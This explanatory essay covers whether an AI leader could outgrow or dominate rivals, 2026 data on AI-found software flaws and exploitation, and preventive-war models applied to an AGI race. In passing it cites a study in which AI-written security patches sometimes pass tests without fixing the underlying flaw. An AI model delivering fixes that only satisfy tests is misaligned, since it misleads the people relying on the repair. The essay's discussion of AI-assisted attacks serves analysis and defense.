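In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country ahead in AI could, without threatening anyone, keep growing until it produced almost everything. Economies have recently grown at roughly steady rates, which leave their relative sizes unchanged. But AI and robots would let a country turn output into more labor, which produces more output, so its growth rate might keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

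He illustrates the idea with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to output:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output, and the growth rate at any moment is kY. Suppose k = 1/1200, the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else has 40, and there is no trade or copying between them.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Everyone else's growth rate |
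|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 10% | 5% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 100% | 9.1% |

At year 20 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. Most of the change in shares comes in the last few years, and by year 10 the leader has gained only seven percentage points.

Everyone else stays exactly ten years behind the leader. They reach 60 units at year 10 and would reach 240 at year 25. Even with this constant delay, the leader's output grows from one and a half times theirs to eleven times theirs between those years.

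#### Trade and self-sufficiency

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it tried to grow on its own, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. That threshold applies only if the others stay united. A leader with 40 units of output would fall behind a united bloc with 60, but it would outgrow two separate blocs with 30 each.

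Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. His figure works if the eightfold rise is in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, from one-third to eight-thirds, since a 25% share can't rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

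But no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a leader could bear this if growth were fast enough to make up the loss quickly, or could threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

The later the break comes, the faster the leader recovers. In the example above, the leader's output becomes infinite 1,200/Y years after any given date, where Y is its output on that date. At year 15, that point is five years away, but if the break cut output to a third and output recovered only through growth, it would be 15 years away. At year 19, the same break would lengthen the wait from one year to three. A patient leader would therefore keep trading until growth was very fast, which would give rivals time to catch up or organize against it.

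#### Copying

Davidson takes copying most seriously. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, but those behind can copy it, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made similar systems much easier for others to build. Anyone who can buy a robot can also take it apart to learn how to copy it.

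He also expects companies to spread the technology for profit. American AI would be most useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI company might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, German firms might keep most of the gains. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales and risk losing customers to Chinese rivals.

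Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its existing chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try to outgrow the rest.

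The members of such a bloc would have to trust one another. If 51 people with equal shares of the economy can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Some people might foresee this and prefer that no bloc form at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

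A temporary lead might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed the same share of the solar system's resources would keep its advantage even after others had copied all its technology.

A company could conceivably do the same. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines. If that stock doubled every month for nine months, it would exceed the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. He thinks doubling that fast is unlikely soon after AGI and estimates about a year per doubling. The company would then need about nine years, and its monopoly probably wouldn't last nearly that long. He later added that doubling could be faster if AI had first rapidly improved itself.

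### Whether copying would speed up too

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that Davidson overrates copying because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than today, rivals' engineers would still need months or years to understand a new machine, which would be obsolete by then. Leaks might also become rarer, since few people would know the secrets once AI did the research.

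Suppose it normally takes two years to copy a product. If the leader's progress speeds up a hundredfold and copying doesn't, the leader makes what would once have been 200 years of progress before the copy is ready. If copying speeds up a hundredfold too, the copy takes about a week, and the leader makes only two years' worth in that time. In terms of the RAND model, the rate at which a lead fades has to keep up with the rate at which the leader creates new advantages.

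Davidson thought copying would speed up because the followers would have advanced AI too. Copiers start with more clues than inventors do, so he saw no reason why AI should help them less. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries whose AI was nearly as good as the leader's, but he was thinking of a leader whose rivals were several months behind when AI began to improve itself rapidly. He estimated that a six-month lead, with progress at a hundred times the normal pace, is like a 50-year lead in military technology today.

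After that exchange, they disagreed mainly about the order of events. Davidson accepted that followers six months behind might copy too slowly during a burst of AI improvement. But he expected the followers' AI to be about as good as the leader's once the burst died down. If building robots and factories would still take years at that point, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo expected the burst and the construction to overlap, so that the leader would own most of the useful factories before anyone matched its AI.

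Existing companies could also slow the leader down. ASML, a Dutch firm, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. It might refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the second-place company instead. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, pay its suppliers to build the machines elsewhere, or steal its data.

### How far behind the followers are

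Nobody can observe copying after transformative AI, but several groups measure how far today's followers trail the leaders. Many of these comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download. These comparisons roughly indicate what a newcomer with enough chips could run without doing its own research.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a set of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capability, which is closer to military power, at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security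 Institute (AISI), puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyber capability, earlier in 2026 | 4–7 months |
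| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but only four to six months behind on tests with public ones. Developers may train on public questions or similar material, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

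The measured gap also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a repeating cycle in which open models approach the leaders and a new closed model then pulls away. For example, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

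A gap in months can also understate how far the newest models have jumped ahead. Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so four months of average progress is just under five points. Yet the average gap in the first months of 2026 was eight points, or nearly seven months at that pace. This can happen when a closed model scores higher than the level an open model later reaches. All these comparisons cover only models the public can buy or download, and both leaders and followers may have better ones in private.

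The comparisons also cover only the technology gap, the first of the three gaps in the RAND model. The hardware gap looks wider. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, describes training models directly on user feedback as a first clear chance for closed developers to pull ahead. That would be a real case of the learning loop that β measures, since the developer with the most users would get the most feedback.

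So far the technology gap has neither closed nor kept widening. Copying could still be strong, with the leader's extra spending offsetting it. In the RAND model, if λx is −0.3 and that spending adds 0.1 a year to the log gap, the two effects balance at a log gap of 0.33, or a 40% advantage. If the extra spending stopped, the log gap would halve in 2.3 years. Much weaker copying and a smaller push from the leader could also produce a steady gap, and the measured lags don't show which explanation is right.

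If progress sped up, followers who stayed the same number of months behind would be missing more progress, as the ten-year delay in Davidson's equation shows. At ten times the present pace, a 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. To stay as close as they were in December 2026, followers would have to cut the lag to about nine days.

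## Software security in 2026 as a test of attack and defense

A lead in AI unsettles the balance of power only if whoever holds it can use it to attack successfully. During 2026, AI became very good at finding flaws in software, and it was available to both attackers and the people who maintain the software. Computer networks therefore provide the first large body of evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

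### When more effort on both sides favors defense

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why the prospects of attackers and defenders may change even if both double their spending. A wall along half a country's border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, so doubling the budget to finish the wall gives much more than twice the protection. France stopped its Maginot Line short of the Belgian border, apparently in part to save money, and in 1940 Germany invaded through Belgium. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have defended itself better.

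Garfinkel and Dafoe measure this effect by holding the ratio of the two budgets fixed and asking how the attacker's expected success changes as both budgets grow. Their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on undiscovered software flaws follow the same pattern. When budgets are small, increasing both helps the attacker, who uses the extra money to find gaps, but once budgets are large enough for the defender to have closed nearly all the gaps, further increases help the defender.

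A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. With each unit of effort, a searcher finds half of the flaws it has not yet found. The attacker can use only flaws that it has found and the defender has not.

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance the attacker has at least one |
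|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 6 | over 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 4 | 94% | 6 | over 99% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 0.02 | 2% |

The attacker does best when each side finds about half of the flaws. As both sides find more than that, the defender's position improves, but an attacker may need only one open flaw, so the defender is not safe until almost no flaws are left to find.

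The example assumes that the defender closes flaws as soon as it finds them. Suppose each side puts in eight units of effort, but a fifth of the defender's fixes never reach the machines that need them. The attacker then has about 20 usable flaws instead of 0.4. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps these organizations only if they spend money on defense.

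### A hundred thousand flaws

Public registries give each newly disclosed software flaw a number. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 such flaws for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). By another count, there were about 48,000 in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI.

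Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4% of the total, the same share as in the first half of the year. Because the total is growing fast, the number of exploited flaws is too. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that attackers first exploited between January and June. By mid-November, VulnCheck's count for the year was 1,363. If the two counts are comparable, the pace rose from about 80 a month in the first half to more than 190 a month afterwards. In July, Garrity reported that exploitation was growing much more slowly than disclosure, but that no longer seems true.

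The share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.9% in early 2025 before it leveled off, according to Garrity and to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. It may rise later, since evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw becomes public. Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

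Microsoft's monthly fixes look better for the defense. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that Microsoft fixed a then-record 570 security flaws in July 2026, nearly 400 in August, nearly 1,000 in September, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed | Flaws attackers were already using |
|---|---|---|
| July | 570 | 3 |
| August | 398 | 1 |
| September | 974 | 2 |
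| October | over 1,400 | 1 |
| November | 1,093 | 1 |

A year earlier Microsoft had fixed about 100 flaws a month, and the October batch alone was larger than its total for any earlier full year. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. The number of flaws that attackers found first did not rise along with the number fixed, so Microsoft seems to be finding most of its flaws before attackers do, though it can count only the attacks it knows about. Garrity's wider data show a similar pattern, with attackers striking on or before the day of publication in 29% of cases in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026.

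Attackers have had some success with AI too. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that in May, Google said it had found the first attack that it believed criminals had built with AI to exploit an unknown flaw, and that it had stopped them before they could use it widely. But the flaws that AI finds do not seem unusually dangerous so far. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

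### Finding, fixing and installing

A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than writing or installing fixes.

Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, lets selected companies and open-source developers search for software flaws with Anthropic's Mythos model. By early October the project had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had checked only about 6,000. Anthropic said the bottleneck was its human capacity to check them.

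Fixes were rarer still. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger for November 2 listed 5,276 findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, and marked 217 of them (4%) as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the project added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2.

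These figures probably make the defense look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The ledger may also be out of date, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes the ledger lists. Some reports need no fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

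AI can also write fixes, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Few repairs succeeded. The models often closed some routes and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and newer models may do better.

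Organizations are slow to install fixes because they first test whether a fix will break something else. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October, and the security company Tenable finds that the delay is growing. Attackers have meanwhile sped up, with the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity.

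If three months means about 90 days, attackers used to reach the typical exploited flaw a month after the typical organization had patched it. They now reach it ten days before that organization patches it. The figures come from different samples, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the change is bad for organizations that patch slowly.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Greig reports that Google's researchers suspect attackers of using AI mainly to study published fixes and warnings, since this may be easier than discovering new flaws. An AI agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its becoming public, and five more groups were doing so within a week. In June the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

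### The PHP emergency

The most alarming case of the year involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in it leaked before a fix was ready. The flaws could let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in, and they affected versions dating back to 2012.

PHP's developers released the fix on October 21. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon later found signs of an attempted attack on October 17. The security firm OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, OffSeq, 2026). Over 48 hours the decoys recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses.

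This time, website owners took less than three months to act. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fix, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Some attacks succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but mass attacks did not follow in the first days, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

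*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) recounts that by December people were debating whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks cannot settle that debate, since the flaws may have been harder to use than people feared, or the attacks may have failed to appear because so many owners acted within hours. Either way, the episode shows that organizations can install a fix much faster than usual when they are frightened enough, though they could hardly do so for each of Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October.

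*Node2Shell* (Claessens, 2026) describes a more ordinary case from the same month. Fixes for a flaw in Node.js and .NET, two other widely used systems, came out first, and attackers then targeted machines that did not have them.

### Months or years

How soon defense catches up depends heavily on who owns the software. Microsoft fixed about 3,500 flaws between September and November. At that pace, it would clear a backlog as large as the one in Anthropic's ledger in just over four months, compared with about 13 years at the ledger's average pace since April. An AI power with plenty of engineers might secure its own most important systems within months. Its hospitals, electricity companies and small suppliers might take years, so attackers would target them instead.

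New code also adds new flaws. Let S be the stock of flaws, b the number that developers add each year and f the rate at which they close existing ones:

dS/dt = b − fS

The stock of open flaws settles at b/f, where b is the number of new flaws a year and f is the closing rate. With 2,000 new flaws a year and a closing rate of 0.2 a year, it stays at 10,000. If AI doubles the closing rate, the stock falls toward 5,000 and gets halfway there in about 1.7 years. If AI raises the closing rate tenfold, the stock falls toward 1,000 and gets halfway there in about four months. But if AI also multiplies the number of new flaws by ten, the stock stays at 10,000.

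Nobody has a good estimate of b for AI-written code. In *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026), a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology warns against taking people out of software development. The tests by Mierczuk and colleagues suggest that even automated repairs can add flaws. AI products have also become targets, and Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in them in the first half of 2026.

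Duplicates give a rough estimate of how many existing flaws researchers have already found. Anthropic's ledger lists 1,654 findings that were duplicates and 5,276 that were not, so about 24% were duplicates. If Anthropic and everyone else had searched independently, others would have found about a quarter of the flaws within Anthropic's reach. In the 100-flaw example, a quarter is before the peak, when more searching by both sides still helps the attacker. The true share is probably lower, because everyone tends to find the easy flaws first and some duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeats.

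The number of flaws that AI can find also grows as AI improves. The PHP flaws had existed for years before anyone reported them. Each new generation of models could uncover more old flaws, and whoever has the model first can search for them before anyone else. In 2026 many defenders got early access from Anthropic. But other developers' models have recently trailed the leaders by only four to seven months in cyber capability, and a three-month delay in installing fixes would use up much of that lead. The settling period may therefore include several short periods of danger, which would keep recurring until a new model found little that the last one had missed.

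Besides closing flaws, a defender can detect an intruder who has already broken in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attack as a series of barriers and compares the speed of detection with the speed of the intruder. In a simple version, an intruder gets past n barriers unnoticed with probability exp(−nr), where r is the defender's speed advantage. With seven barriers and r = 1, about one attack in 1,100 succeeds. If AI makes intruders twice as fast and detection no faster, r falls to 0.5 and one attack in 33 succeeds. The defender would need 14 barriers to restore the old odds. Defenders can also slow everything down, for example by requiring a person to approve large transfers. Intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

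### People and buildings

A software company can copy a finished fix to a million machines almost for free, but a vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured, and be injected into each person. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, but the first fully tested vaccine was not available until December. Better ventilation would help against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, but builders would have to install it one building at a time.

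Biology may also lack the finite list of flaws that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument depends on. Defenders can fix a software flaw permanently, but they can't rewrite the human body to remove everything a germ might exploit. A defender with better AI could still lose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

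The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, though one study is thin evidence. The report also notes that AI built for defense may speed up attack, because the same knowledge is often useful for both. If attackers keep this advantage, AI powers could settle their contest in computer networks and still face danger from engineered diseases for years afterward. Some of that danger would come from small groups, which a stable balance among governments would not deter.

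### From software to military stability

The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from ordinary software and from attacks that somebody noticed. Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep their best flaws secret and save them for a war. Those flaws don't appear in registries, so rivals could each be ready to disable the other's power grid even when the rate of known exploitation is low. A website can go offline for a day while its owner installs a fix, but taking an air-defense network offline during a crisis would have the same effect as a successful attack.

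If two AI powers use the same operating system, a government that finds a flaw in it can report the flaw to protect its own machines, or leave them exposed so that it can still break into its rival's. In 2026 companies and independent researchers did much of the reporting, and a government preparing for war might try to stop them.

Other weapons may not follow the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that more spending on both sides could eventually favor defense against drone swarms but probably not against missiles. The survival of nuclear forces also depends on much more than secure computers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that the offense-defense balance can mean many things, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and the incentive to launch it. It argues that asking which side is ahead overall is probably not useful, and recommends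 helping the defense either way.

Even a steady shift toward defense could be dangerous. A contest that strongly favored attack at first would have to pass through a period of moderate advantage for attackers, which is the worst case for states in the model by Bressler and colleagues. An AI power that expected its rival's networks to be secure by next year would also have a reason to attack them before then.

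## War caused by fast shifts in power, and promises of restraint

If an AI power attacks because its rival's networks will be secure next year, it is reacting to a coming change in relative strength. Political scientists have worked out roughly how fast power can shift before such changes lead to war. The same reasoning explains why rivals find it hard to believe a promise of restraint from a state that is about to become much stronger.

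### Why states fight when fighting is wasteful

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off reaching the same final settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops rational governments from doing so and rejects several familiar answers. No world government prevents states from attacking one another, but that doesn't explain why they would choose war over a deal that would leave both sides better off. Fear of a growing rival isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the rival has good reason to offer concessions to prevent an attack.

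Fearon thinks two explanations remain. One is that governments have private information about their strength or determination, and reasons to bluff about it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and Japan could not have explained its war plan without spoiling it.

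AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. A secret cyberattack might also have compromised one side before a confrontation began, so both sides could expect to win.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's motives. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its new strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia could have pressed harder and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon concludes that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would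 later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

Some disputes are over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that these disputes are commitment problems too. If each side has an even chance of winning the throne in a war, they could toss a coin for it and avoid the damage of fighting, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

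Powell also argues that private information explains some wars poorly. By the summer of 1939, British leaders understood Hitler's aims better than they had a few years earlier, and this made them more willing to fight. Better intelligence and franker diplomacy would therefore remove only some of the danger of war among AI powers.

### How fast is too fast

Fearon's model of preventive war shows how large a shift in power has to be. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. Each counts next year's benefits as δ times this year's, so having everything forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and the winner takes everything for good. War costs the declining state c, which it pays once. Fighting now is therefore worth

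p/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything in dispute, which is worth 1. Next year its chance of winning will have dropped by Δ, and the rising state will offer it only just enough to make war unattractive. Waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c]

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms gives

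δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + (1 − δ)c

The left side is how much the declining state will lose over all later years because its strength is falling. If its strength were not falling, a yearly share of p − (1 − δ)c would be enough to keep it from fighting. The right side is the most that the rising state can add to that share this year.

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the condition becomes 9Δ > 0.45, so the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than five percentage points.

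Suppose the declining state expects a fall of ten points. Fighting now is worth 5.5 to it, and waiting is worth at most 5.05. A permanent 56:44 split would be worth 5.6 to the declining state and 4.4 to the rising one. War would be worth 5.5 and 3.5 (if the rising state also loses 0.5 by fighting), so both prefer the split. But next year the rising state could cut the declining state's share from 56% to 45%, and the declining state would have no reason to fight over it. Because both foresee this, they can't make the deal.

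| Declining state's chance of winning now | δ | c | Largest one-year fall that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.3 points |
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 points |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.5 points |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.2 points |
| 60% | 0.9 | 2 | 6.7 points |

A strong state tolerates less decline before going to war than a weak one does, because it already expects to get most of what is in dispute and the rising state has little more to offer it. A patient state also tolerates less, because it cares more about the years after the decline.

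Making the war four times as costly, as in the last row, changes surprisingly little. The state pays that cost once, but the decline lasts forever. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. Very patient states then fight only if

Δ > d/(1 − d)

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a shift in power has to exceed 11 percentage points to cause war. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. An AI power that expected nuclear retaliation would expect destruction on that scale, so the attacks to worry about are those that a leader expects to stay limited.

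The same threshold applies to the advantage of striking first. If attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), patient states can't settle peacefully, because any pause to negotiate gives the other side a chance to attack. Fearon doubts that this advantage is often large enough to cause war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 thought it was very large, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer. Fearon expects a first-strike advantage to make other quarrels harder to settle, because it leaves fewer deals that satisfy both sides.

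### Slower change and faster talks

In the model, the rising state can hand over only a limited amount each year, so the speed of a shift matters more than its total size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40% in equal yearly steps. The next table shows how much of the disputed prize it would need in the first year to stay at peace.

| The fall takes | Fall per year | Share needed in the first year | Result |
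|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 points | 235% | War |
| 2 years | 10 points | 145% | War |
| 4 years | 5 points | 100% | Peace, barely |
| 8 years | 2.5 points | 78% | Peace |
| 20 years | 1 point | 64% | Peace |

In this model, a shift in power that would be peaceful over eight years causes war if AI makes it happen in two. Slowing the shift to eight years would lengthen the unsettled period but keep it peaceful.

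Faster negotiation doesn't have the same effect. If the two sides met every month, each meeting would deal with a smaller loss of power, but the rising state would also have only a month's worth of benefits to offer. With the other numbers unchanged, the largest fall in power that can happen peacefully is about 0.4 points a month, or 4.8 points a year, which is slightly less than with yearly meetings.

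Frequent meetings can even do harm if power shifts on a single date, such as the day a new weapon enters service. A sudden fall of four points is tolerable if the rising state can hand over a full year's benefits beforehand, but causes war if it can hand over only one month's. Quick communication still helps correct false alarms, which was the purpose of the 1963 hotline.

A rising state might do better to give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that in older European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. An AI leader could similarly share chips or access to its best models.

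Giving away a source of power can create a new problem, because the recipient can use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more concessions. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed. Powell finds that bargaining over a source of power can stay peaceful if each concession changes the balance only slightly, but may fail if one concession changes it a lot. A government could transfer chips a few thousand at a time, but handing over a copy of its best model would be a much larger single step.

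The model also simplifies war by assuming that victory settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the model doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially relevant to an attack on data centres, since the victim can rebuild them and the attacker will then face the same choice. Because such an attack only delays the victim, it should tempt a government less than the model suggests, unless the attacker would also lose much less than in a full war.

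Governments may also fight wars that don't benefit their countries. In another of Powell's models, a governing faction that wins a war is more likely to stay in power. Suppose whoever governs gets 80% of the country's benefits and the opposition gets 20%. The faction in office has a 50% chance of staying there in peacetime and a 90% chance after a victory. The country would win a war with probability 70%, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize. The country should accept any peaceful offer above 63% of the prize, and its rival would offer up to 73%. But the governing faction would reject anything below 93%, so the two countries fight.

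Powell adds that a war may look cheaper than paying for deterrence forever. President Eisenhower raised this worry in 1953, during the debate over preventive war.

### Preventive attack over AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), an early version of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. According to a passage Clark quotes from the final version, the framework has four key variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond roughly to Δ, p and c. The fourth affects how bad the later peace would be, and includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

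The study bases its low estimate of the probability of war on three scenarios. Patell and Guest put the probability at the low end of the published range, and the MAIM proposal puts it at the high end.

The model helps explain why the study finds that a monopolist is more likely to attack than a follower. A monopolist with a 90% chance of winning a war tolerates a fall of only 1.7 points in that chance, while a follower with a 30% chance tolerates a fall of 8.3 points. The monopolist may also have better means of attack. This is troubling because the settling period starts when a monopoly ends.

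The choice between war and peace depends on what leaders believe. If a leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a 20-point shift next year, the expected loss is two points and peace is the better choice. At a one-in-two chance, the expected loss is ten points, well above the five-point limit in the main example. A briefing that changes a leader's mind about AGI could therefore make war attractive even without any technical progress.

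Clark says people who advise governments face a dilemma, because explaining how much AGI might matter could raise the risk of attack, but hiding its importance from leaders seems crazy. Hiding it would also be dangerous, since leaders who found out late would have less time to arrange concessions. An abstract reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

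According to the study, leaders might attack only if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could stop it without a general war. Each belief is possible, but a leader would have to hold all three. Slow diffusion of AI through the economy and the armed forces makes the first less likely, because countries that are behind can expect time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite a later essay on AGI by Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

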